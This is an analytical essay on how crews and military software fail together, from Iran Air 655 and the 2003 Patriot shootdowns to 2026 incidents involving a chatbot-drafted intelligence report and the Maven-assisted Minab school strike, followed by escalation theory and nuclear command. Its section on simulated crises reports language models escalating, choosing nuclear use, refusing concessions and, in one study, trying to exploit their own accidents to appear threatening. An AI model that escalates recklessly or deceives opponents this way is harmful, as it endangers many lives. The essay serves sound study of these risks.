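The few failures that armed forces explain in public tend to be ones they cannot hide, such as those that kill allies or foreign civilians. Two sets of shootdowns, in 1988 and 2003, involved automation older than modern AI. They are still the best evidence on how crews and weapon computers fail together, because official inquiries established what the computers displayed and how people responded. The cases from 2026 involve newer software, but there is much less public evidence about them.

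### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. An Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian air force. Seven minutes later the Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

The ship carried Aegis, a system of radars and computers that tracks aircraft and guides missiles to them. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's inquiry, compared the crew's memories with Aegis's recordings. The recordings showed an airliner climbing steadily inside its assigned airway and sending a civilian transponder code. Early in the flight, however, an operator reported a military code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Aegis had recorded no such code from the airliner. Fogarty's team thought the operator had probably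 left his equipment set to the range of the airport, where it could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The operator also checked a timetable but missed the flight, which had left 27 minutes late.

The crew kept the F-14 label even though one officer called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft. They radioed warnings and got no answer, but they sent most of them on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive. Men at several consoles then reported that the plane was descending towards the ship, when it was still climbing. Captain Will Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft and judged that it was no danger.

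Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stressed men had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected. But the design was part of the problem, because the consoles showed altitude only as a number and operators had to remember the last reading to tell whether a plane was climbing or descending. The inquiry recommended better displays. Some later analysts also point to Aegis changing the airliner's track number partway through. The old number then went to a different aircraft, which was descending, so anyone who looked it up would have read out the wrong plane's altitude. If that is what happened, the computer and the operator each did something reasonable and the error came from their interaction, much as in Perrow's theory.

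American officials first said the Vincennes had shot down an F-14, and then that the airliner had been descending outside its corridor. Fogarty's report corrected the second claim within weeks, but the admiral who had headed the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not acknowledge until 1992 that the ship had been in Iranian waters.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Vincennes crew misread a computer that was right. In 2003, Patriot air-defence crews in the Iraq war believed computers that were wrong.

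On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and received no valid reply when it queried the jet's transponder. The crew thought the missile was coming for them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's criteria for such missiles were broad enough to fit an aircraft coming in to land. The Tornado's transponder may have failed without warning the airmen. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, so its crew could not easily check the contact with anyone else. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they did. The board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet once its path changed.

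Two days after that, an American F-16's instruments warned its pilot of a radar lock. The pilot fired at the source and hit a Patriot radar, injuring nobody. On 2 April another Patriot unit tracked a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) recounts that an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The system was in automatic mode and had a target, so it fired.

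The blame for the Tornado divides fairly clearly among the computer that misclassified it, the crew that accepted the classification, and the commanders who had decided beforehand how much the crew would be able to check. The Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's panel of scientific advisers, criticised all three in 2005. It noted that the Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, which is not what the crews faced. Even very accurate software will give mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Iraq made nine ballistic missile attacks during the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the Patriots had mistaken an aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 4,000, they would have produced about ten false targets, compared with nine real ones.

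The same kind of mistake recurred at sea two decades later. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two American Super Hornets returning from strikes in Yemen for anti-ship cruise missiles, as Task & Purpose reported from the Navy's investigation. The ship hit the first jet, whose crew ejected. Its second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, and the ship tracked a third jet without firing. Elsewhere in the strike group, a display correctly showed one of the supposed missiles with a blue track, the colour for friendly forces. A legal officer noticed this at 11:25 p.m., the minute in which the firing began, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

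The investigators blamed the captain's judgement and his team, which could not help him regain his grasp of the situation. They wrote that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025). The Navy released a redacted version of their report within a year, and the admiral who led the inquiry recommended sending it to dozens of units.

Investigations do not always establish which weapon caused an accident. After a friendly-fire incident in Kuwait during the 2026 war with Iran, most observers suspected a Kuwaiti Patriot, but anonymous officials blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* treats the episode as a warning about automation, but that conclusion is premature if a pilot fired the missile.

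### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that a chatbot had helped to write. Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Biddle called this incident a near-war.

It began with intelligence on the ship's manifest from US Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii headquarters for American special forces in the region. An analyst asked a chatbot about this material. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it across the military.

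The report caused alarm, and commanders planned to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report. They found that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, and the boarding did not go ahead.

All of this comes from four people whom CNN did not name, and the article, reprinted by nuclear-news (2026), shows that not all four vouched for every part of it. Two described the preparations to board. One of those two and a third person said that aircraft were in the air. A single source called the report "entirely false" and said that it had "almost started a war". TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* attributes those two remarks to different people, which makes the most dramatic claim look better supported than it is. Its headline also wrongly describes the components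 as nuclear arms. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) also summarises CNN, so the wide coverage rests on one investigation.

Neither the Pentagon nor the Hawaii command responded to CNN's request for comment. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* noted that neither had issued a statement, and no public confirmation, denial or inquiry seems to have followed. The basic story is probably right, because the details are specific and several people gave overlapping accounts. But CNN could not learn what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The article also omits the name of the ship, the date and the rank of whoever approved the operation.

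It is also unclear what kind of mistake the software made. CNN calls it a hallucination, which usually means that a language model invented a fact. But the chatbot was working from real intelligence and may have drawn a bad inference from ambiguous material, such as equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses. A human analyst could make that error too. The difference matters for prevention because a reviewer can catch an invented fact by looking for its source, but needs to know the subject to catch a bad inference from genuine sources.

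The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first, because it put the chatbot's answer in the format of a standard report, where it looked like the work of a trained analyst. Many officers would treat the same answer with some suspicion if they saw it in a chatbot window. The error could get through without carelessness at every stage, since each reader could assume that an earlier one had checked it. The Vincennes crew passed on the F-14 label in a similar way, but they had only minutes and believed that they were under attack. The people who read the report on the ship were not under fire and presumably had longer to ask where its main claim came from.

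Some of the conditions that allowed the error were widespread. Officials told CNN that the government has no common standard for verifying what such tools produce, and one source said that similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. Several said that young analysts are especially likely to trust the tools. Older officials complained of pressure to produce intelligence faster, and one of the sources said that AI lets people reach a bad idea sooner.

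The source's claim that the report nearly started a war looks too strong in light of an earlier case. In 1993 American officials accused a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American ships and aircraft shadowed it for weeks, and inspectors who searched it in a Saudi port found no such chemicals. The case also shows that intelligence agencies could be wrong about a Chinese cargo long before they had chatbots. China protested loudly, but nobody fired. However, a surprise boarding by armed troops in the middle of a war would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection in port.

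### The school in Minab

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, is the deadliest recent case in which investigators reportedly found that AI played a part. Two American Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) cites the provincial governor as saying the strike happened at 10:45 a.m., an hour after the attacks on Iran began.

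Counts of the dead differ. The most detailed comes from Minab's prosecutor, who gave a final toll of 156 in April. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists these as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, one teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a clinic technician. The prosecutor counted 73 boys among the pupils, so the common description of the school as a girls' school is at least incomplete. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, and Arab News reports at least 168 dead.

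The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports what officials who worked on the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg anonymously. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, and American databases listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. By 2017, years before the war, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

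In February 2026 the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. To prepare, planners at Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps with targeting. Staff had once needed hours to draw up lists of proposed targets, and Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. The school was entered into Maven with its old military label, alongside other potential targets, and was among those recommended for the first day.

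Some of the staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for identifying such deficiencies and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. A person familiar with the work said that after the strike the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and that the function has already caught some anomalies.

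After an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, the Pentagon built up another check, teams that studied the risk to civilians before an attack. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut those teams by about 90%, and Central Command's went from ten people to one. None of the remaining staff reviewed the school. A review was not mandatory, and the officials did not know whether one would have raised doubts about the site.

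The reported finding that connects AI to the strike is narrow. It is that people relied too much on the software, and it comes from anonymous accounts of an unpublished report. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* rightly points out that the reporting does not show an AI system deciding on its own to attack a school. The reporting also does not show that Maven misidentified the building. People had made the original error and left it uncorrected for years.

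American forces made a similar mistake in 1999 without AI. They bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after intelligence officers mistook the building for a Yugoslav arms agency and databases still listed the embassy at its former address. Maven may have made the error at Minab harder to catch. Staff who spend hours on a target list have some chance to look at a recent picture and notice a football pitch. If the software does most of the work in minutes, someone has to set aside time for that check.

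In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission judged the strike more harshly, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) notes that the mission's report also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity towards its own people, so the mission was not simply taking Tehran's side. According to Reuters' summary in The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission wrote that the Americans had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and had not properly verified it. Bloomberg's reconstruction omits this detail. Both accounts may be true, but if the commander's supposed presence drove the decision, the software probably mattered less.

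The mission also concluded that the Americans knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. If that is correct, Minab is closer to the case of the commander who knowingly accepts a high error rate than to a pure accident. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Pentagon's Maven project, also put the responsibility on people. He said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

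The Pentagon's own report could settle some of this. Officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for months. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff in October that the report would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. The Senate's draft had similar language, but negotiators had not yet agreed on a final text.

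### What can be inferred from so few cases?

None of these events started a war or reached the scale of Chernobyl, which emptied districts and is projected to cause thousands of deaths. They show that an error involving military software can kill many people or set an armed operation in motion, but not how often this will happen.

Near misses are especially hard to interpret, because how often disasters happen depends both on how many dangerous errors people and software make and on what share of them the checks miss. The case of the Chinese ship is evidence that such errors occur, but also that somebody caught one. The nuclear false alarms that Sagan studied are ambiguous in the same way.

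A single catch is very weak evidence that a check is reliable. A check that misses 95% of dangerous errors still has a 5% chance of catching the first one, so one success cannot rule out a check that bad at the usual 95% confidence level. Ten successes in a row would rule out a miss rate above about 26%, and ruling out one above 5% would take 59. These figures apply only if the same check operates each time.

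That assumption may not hold for the ship. If American forces always check the underlying intelligence before they board a foreign vessel, the system worked, though late. If one officer simply happened to question the report, the next one might go unquestioned. CNN's account does not make clear which was the case, and TechRadar notes that nothing is known about the checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation. This is the most important gap in the story, because the answer determines whether the episode should lower or raise one's estimate of the danger.

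Military AI has many opportunities for error. The Pentagon has said that more than 1.3 million of its personnel used its GenAI.mil platform within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. Most of these were presumably for routine office work. But if there were 30 million prompts and one in a million led to a false report serious enough to launch an operation, there would have been 30 such reports. Nobody outside the government knows whether the true figure is closer to 30 or to zero.

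The known cases are not a representative sample either. The public heard about the ship because the check succeeded and people talked to reporters. If a false report leads to an attack on a remote target and nobody investigates, the military may record the dead as enemy fighters. Secrecy and weak investigation therefore hide some of the worst failures. They also hide errors that a competent reviewer corrected within minutes, since people have little reason to leak a discarded draft. The missing failures and the missing corrections bias the record in opposite directions, by unknown amounts.

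A fair comparison would also need the human error rate. People made these mistakes without AI in the cases of the Yinhe, the Belgrade embassy and the Kabul strike, and software that compared every target with recent satellite images might have prevented the strike on the school in Minab. AI could reduce the number of errors per report and still increase the total if it let analysts produce ten times as many reports. The cases from 2026 don't show whether AI has lowered the error rate or raised the total number of errors.

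These incidents are better evidence about how such failures occur. Someone usually had the right information, or could have found it, before the harm was done. The Aegis system had the airliner's true altitude. Another display in the Gettysburg's strike group marked the jet as friendly, and an analyst had noted the changes at the school seven years before the missiles hit it. In those cases, more accurate software would have helped only if it also brought that information to the person deciding whether to fire.

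## How could a local failure grow into a war?

A faulty weapon can harm only what is within its reach. It leads to war only if the other side responds and each response provokes another. This is called *escalation*. RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study for the US Air Force, defines it as an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. People can disagree about where a threshold lies. During the Vietnam War, North Vietnamese forces made heavy use of Laos and Cambodia, but when American forces later launched major operations there, many people, including Americans, saw that as a serious escalation.

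### Accidental and inadvertent escalation

Suppose a navy sends an armed, uncrewed boat to shadow a rival's frigate in a disputed strait. If a software error causes the boat to ram the frigate while turning, or to fire because it classified a signal flare as gunfire, that is *accidental escalation*, because the state did not intend to commit the escalatory act.

Now suppose the boat works perfectly. Its commander orders it to follow the frigate at 300 metres, as crewed patrol boats have done for years. But the rival's navy has seen Ukrainian sea drones full of explosives sink Russian warships, so it has an unannounced rule to treat any uncrewed boat within 500 metres as an attack. Sending the boat so close is *inadvertent escalation*, because the commander does it on purpose without knowing that it crosses the rival's red line. Better software might prevent the ramming, but the commander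 would still not know about the 500-metre rule.

Some mistakes fit neither definition. *Preventing The Unthinkable* (2022), from the Hague think tank HCSS, considers three ways Russia and the West might escalate unintentionally. One is a Russian attack based on wrong intelligence. Russia would intend the attack and know how serious it was, but its reason would be false. The American plan to board a Chinese ship in 2026 was a mistake of this kind. The other two scenarios are the accidental targeting of NATO assets and an attack on command systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. This last attack would be inadvertent escalation if the attacker was thinking only of the conventional forces.

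### From a collision to an exchange of fire

Suppose the boat rams the frigate and kills two sailors. The best time to prevent escalation is before the collision. The navy could program the boat to slow down near other ships, lock its gun until a person unlocks it, and assign a supervisor who can halt the boat. The supervisor is the weakest of these safeguards, since jamming can cut the radio link and a boat at 40 knots covers 100 metres in about five seconds.

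After the collision, the frigate's captain has to judge whether it was an attack. The captain can see that a rival navy's boat has hit the ship, but can't see the software's logs. If the boat then stops and doesn't fire, and nothing else moves, an accident is more likely, and a captain who waits a minute will probably see that. But if the rival navy sent four boats with the same software, the same glare off the water could make them all swerve at once, which would look like a coordinated attack.

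The frigate may respond before its captain has judged the situation. Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that since at least the 1980s countries have had air and missile defences with automatic modes, for threats that arrive too fast for people to handle. If the frigate had a similar system switched on for small boats, it could sink the other three before anyone had decided what the collision meant. If those boats were set to return fire, they might shoot back. Keeping both systems under manual control would stop this, but would leave the frigate more exposed to a real attack. Scharre also points out that people can follow vague orders, such as to defend themselves without starting a war. He doubts that AI systems would understand the consequences of their actions as people do.

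The boat's owners now need time to explain. Engineers have to recover the logs, perhaps from a boat on the seabed, while the rival's public watches film of dead sailors. An early claim that it was an accident is weak evidence, because a state that had attacked deliberately would say the same. Recalling every boat of that type would be more convincing, since an attacker would not want to give them up. A working telephone line between the two commands and an existing agreement on how to handle incidents at sea would also help. *El mundo debe tomar conciencia de los riesgos de la IA* (2026), an Economist editorial published in Spanish by Infobae, calls for more direct lines between people in rival countries as machines speed everything up.

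If the rival receives no explanation, it may sink the ship that controlled the boats and consider this a proportionate response. The boats' owners may consider it far out of proportion, because the ship had 60 people on board and the boats were uncrewed. Accidental escalation would then have led to inadvertent escalation.

There were four chances to stop the chain: at the error, the captain's reading of it, the response and the explanation. To take invented numbers, if each failed one time in five, independently of the others, all four would fail once in 625 collisions. If a crisis raised each failure rate to one in two, all four would fail once in 16. The same collision could therefore be far more dangerous in a crisis, which weakens every safeguard at once. Crews expect an attack, commanders switch on automatic defences and governments distrust what they hear.

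### Flash war

If automated systems on both sides react to each other faster than people can intervene, the result could be a *flash war*. The name comes from the flash crash of 2010. In the regulators' disputed account, an automated program set off the crash when it began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. High-frequency trading programs bought some of these contracts and then sold them rapidly to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Between 2:42 and 2:47 the Dow Jones index of leading shares fell by about 600 points, taking its loss for the day to nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%. It regained most of the 600 points in the next 20 minutes.

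The recovery began at 2:45:28, when a circuit breaker in the futures exchange's software halted trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices there soon stopped falling. Scharre argues that war has no equivalent because nobody can call a timeout. An exchange can halt everyone's trading because all the traders use its system, but no one has that power over two hostile navies. The sinking of a ship also can't be undone, whereas the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 of that afternoon's trades.

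Competition can push armed forces to make their systems faster and field them early. Scharre quotes Robert Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States should respond if its rivals' machines made decisions that were faster but bad. However, Scharre expects large battles between cooperating swarms to be several decades away, and said that most drones in Ukraine were still remotely controlled.

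The analogy with trading is also limited because forces and weapons take time to reach their targets and ammunition runs out. A frigate at 30 knots needs almost two hours to cover 100 kilometres, and a drone at 180 kilometres an hour needs about half an hour. Even a cruise missile at 900 kilometres an hour takes four minutes to fly 60 kilometres. Cyberattacks are an exception because they need no travel time. Trading programs can reuse money thousands of times a minute, but a launcher with eight missiles is empty after eight shots. Two automated flotillas that started firing at each other would probably run out of targets or ammunition within minutes. Turning such a flash battle into a war would still require decisions by people, who would have time to think. The risk is greatest where opposing forces are already within range of each other, as in a crowded strait or along a front line.

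Leaders have often used such time to hold back. Lin-Greenberg (2024), in *Wars are not accidents*, argues that few wars have begun without policymakers' authorisation. He notes that the United States did not retaliate when Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane over Cuba in 1962. In January 2024 an Iranian-backed group killed three American soldiers with a drone, and that April Iran fired a large salvo of drones and missiles at Israel. Neither attack led to full-scale war at the time.

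The two cases from 2024 led to limited retaliation. American aircraft struck dozens of targets in Iraq and Syria, and Israel struck a site in Iran. The United States and Israel have both fought Iran since Lin-Greenberg wrote. Those wars began with deliberate decisions, which fits his claim, but an incident that doesn't start a war can still add to the hostility that later leads to one.

The Cuban case is the strongest support for his argument, but it also shows a risk of automation. President Kennedy's advisers had agreed beforehand that if the Soviets shot down a spy plane, American aircraft would bomb the missile site responsible. When the Soviets did shoot one down, Kennedy chose to wait. Software programmed to carry out the plan would have bombed the site. The record of restraint is therefore good evidence about crises in which leaders had time to reconsider, but weaker evidence about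 those in which a machine acts first.

### Language models in simulated crises

Military staff may well ask a chatbot what to do after a collision like the one in the strait, even though armed forces are unlikely to let one command a fleet. Researchers have tested how models behave in such situations by having them play governments in simulated crises.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early test. Eight copies of one model each led an invented country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers scored each action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. Another model described the consequences after each day. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios, for a total of 150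 runs.

All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant fall in its escalation scores over the 14 days. Scores sometimes jumped by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted these jumps. But GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in at most about 0.2% of their actions. GPT-4-Base, a version without the usual training on human feedback, used them in about 7% of its actions. All these models are now obsolete, and Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept. They also gave some of the countries conflicting goals, so the countries had reasons to fight even in the "neutral" scenario.

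Users can easily change such results. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the neutral scenario with a small model called Mistral 7B, running each version ten times. Reducing the randomness of the model's answers almost to zero cut the average escalation score by 48%. Telling the model to think privately about de-escalation before acting cut it by 57%, and nuclear strikes disappeared. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature, but their result comes from one model in one scenario. If fewer than 50 words can make a model much calmer, a carelessly worded order might make it more aggressive. They also didn't measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims, so a country that never responded to anything would score very well.

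Comparisons between AI models and human players give mixed results. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a crisis much like the one in the strait. An American carrier group faces many small Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and the players recommend rules for using a new AI weapon. In the second round, the weapon misfires and causes Chinese casualties, and the players must plan what to do next. The researchers also had three OpenAI models simulate teams of players, with 80 games for each set-up.

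GPT-4o, the newest of the three models, chose nine of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on ten actions, and the older GPT-3.5 on 16. GPT-4 and GPT-4o let the AI weapon choose targets more often than the experts did, but the models were not simply more aggressive, because all three also chose more often to hold fire unless fired upon. Their simulated debates were oddly polite. Describing all the players as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference.

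Among expert teams that had chosen de-escalation in the first round, 65% took steps classed as aggressive after the misfire, even though their own side's weapon had caused the casualties. The figure for GPT-4o was 86%. Telling the experts that the weapon was more or less accurate, or that its crew was better or worse trained, had no detectable effect on their choices. However, with only about 12 teams in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

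In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), a scholar of strategy at King's College London, tested newer models in longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, and the action could differ from the intention they announced in public. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against the other models. With a deadline, it escalated sharply and won six of eight. Payne concedes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effects of the two.

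The games also simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one. Only the side responsible knew that the change was unintended. This happened in 86% of games. Three games ended with a side launching all-out nuclear war, and in two of these an accident had turned a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into the launch. In one, GPT-5.2 had ordered tactical strikes that it called "strictly limited". Both accidents led to all-out nuclear war because the model had already escalated so far, whereas the same rule applied to a diplomatic protest would have done little harm.

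Some models also tried to take advantage of their own accidents. One reasoned that the opponent, not knowing that an earlier move was accidental, might see the model's next nuclear threat as part of a plan. The owners of the boat in the strait could also be tempted to delay explaining an accident if they gain from seeming dangerous.

Payne chose the rule that produced accidents in these games, so their frequency is not evidence of how often real accidents happen. The rule also allowed an accident to make an action more violent but never less.

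The largest recent test is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI. It put 9,514 versions of 151 scenarios to eight models, five times each, for 380,560 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers in which a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to choose no escalation. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

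A rate of 1.9% seems hard to reconcile with nuclear use in 95% of Payne's games, but part of the gap is arithmetic. His games averaged about 16 turns with two decisions each. If every decision carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one in a game would be:

1 − 0.981^31 ≈ 0.45

The rest of the difference probably comes from the set-up. Payne had models compete to win a contest that was already under way, while Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation from a list of five. So a staff that asks many questions in a long crisis could still get dangerous advice, even if the rate per question is low.

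The models were also inconsistent, with all five answers agreeing on only 43% of the escalation prompts. The researchers had set the models to answer with some randomness and shuffled the order of the options, which would produce some disagreement. Still, an officer who asked such a model once would not know whether asking again would change the advice.

These experiments cannot show how likely a war is. The models commanded no real forces and had no superiors to overrule them, and a model may treat a simulated war as a game to be won. The models tested by Payne and by Jensen and colleagues are also older than the best ones at the end of 2026. The experiments are better evidence that a model's advice can change with a deadline, the wording of a question, or chance, which is a serious fault in an adviser during a crisis.

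### How large could a conventional accident be?

If nobody retaliated, the damage would depend on the weapon and what it hit. On 6 July 2026, a group of AI-guided Russian drones flew towards Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine, beyond their operators' control. Moffett (2026) writes in *Faster, not wiser* that developers had trained them to attack fuel canisters, and that the Russians had identified some near a petrol station. One drone made a navigation error and exploded near people running for shelter, killing three. Moffett calls this the first reported use of such weapons against civilians, and thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets was probably a war crime. The deaths were accidental in that the drone missed its target, but its users had accepted an obvious danger to anyone near a petrol station.

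Older accidents with automated weapons were much deadlier. The worst, the shooting down of Iran Air 655, killed 290 people. But even that is far from a global catastrophe, which Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, define as at least a million deaths across several regions within a few years. They concluded that swarms of autonomous drones were unlikely to kill that many people in the near term.

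Maas and colleagues base their argument on cost and production. They cite an estimate by the physicist Anthony Aguirre that small killer drones might cost $100 each. If half of them succeeded, killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones, which would cost $20 million, or $40 million if doubled to cover delivery. Maas and colleagues compare this with $48.5 million for an American Minuteman missile with three nuclear warheads, and suggest that swarms might be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction. They also cite a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. But they accept that a determined state could make far more, and that civilian factories, which supplied about five million consumer drones in 2020, could make such attacks possible.

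The war in Ukraine has made the production figures out of date. Ukraine's defence ministry said in March 2025 that it planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones that year, and President Vladimir Putin said that Russia had made more than 1.5 million drones of various types in 2024. The 2019 forecast was a poor guide to how many flying weapons the world could build because it covered larger military aircraft, not cheap quadcopters with explosives attached. At $500 per drone, a typical price in Ukraine, the same calculation puts the cost of an attack that kills a million people at $2 billion, which many states could afford.

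Their conclusion still holds, but for different reasons. Most of these drones need a pilot and can fly only short distances. Armies also use them up along a front over a year and do not keep millions ready to launch together. An accident would be even smaller than a deliberate attack, because it could involve only the drones that were armed and in the air when the fault appeared. If an army released 10,000 autonomous drones with a shared flaw and half of them each killed a civilian, 5,000 people would die, more than the World Health Organization's first estimate of Chernobyl's eventual toll. At that rate, killing a million people would take two million drones in flight.

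A few drones could do more damage than a swarm if they hit the wrong place. Maas and colleagues discuss deliberate attacks on nuclear power stations, whose fallout could contaminate land and food, and on narrow shipping canals. A drone that misread its surroundings could also hit one of these targets. Maas and colleagues doubt that even deliberate attacks on them would kill a million people, and see a much greater potential for global catastrophe in the interaction between military AI and nuclear weapons.

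## What would AI change in nuclear warning and command?

NC3 is the system that detects a nuclear attack and carries launch orders. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025). Shanahan, a retired general who once ran Maven, generally favours military AI but has long made an exception for nuclear command.

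### From sensor to launch order

Warning begins with satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines and radars that pick up the missiles once they rise above the horizon. Software has to tell a launch from reflected sunlight and other natural effects, and machine learning does this kind of sorting well if it has good examples to learn from.

A command centre then combines the readings into one picture. In the American system, NORAD, the air defence command in Colorado, receives data from all the warning satellites and radars and sends its assessment to other headquarters. Computers have done some of this work since the late 1950s, when a network called SAGE combined data from hundreds of radars to direct fighters and missiles against Soviet bombers. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023) counts SAGE as artificial intelligence by the standards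 of its day.

Staff officers write attack plans in advance so that a president can choose from a short list of options within minutes. AI could also help update these plans, predict how an opponent would react to each option, or recommend one. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, who headed US Strategic Command, told senators that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", with people keeping authority. Once a leader has decided, the order has to reach the crews with proof that it is genuine. AI might speed its delivery or keep forces working when communications fail.

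Experts disagree about how much AI these systems already contain. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports on a workshop of 30 specialists, who agreed that AI was already used in early warning and signal processing. Shanahan wrote a few months later that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3. They were probably using different definitions of AI. The workshop participants included older programs that follow written rules, and they were unsure whether the United States was even considering generative models. Much of the American system is too old to run modern AI.

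The workshop's participants saw little risk in using AI for maintenance and logistics. They worried about using it for planning, targeting and advising leaders, where the stakes are high, real data are scarce and people may not have time to check the output. They knew of no American guidance for judging proposals to use AI in these ways.

### Always and never

Designers of NC3 face the *always/never dilemma*. Nuclear weapons must always work when the legitimate leader orders their use, and must never go off otherwise. Precautions against one failure tend to make the other more likely. If three people have to approve a launch, a madman or a forged order is less dangerous, but an attack that kills one of the three could prevent retaliation. McDonnell and colleagues therefore treat a failed attempt to use nuclear weapons as a risk, alongside accidental and unauthorised use.

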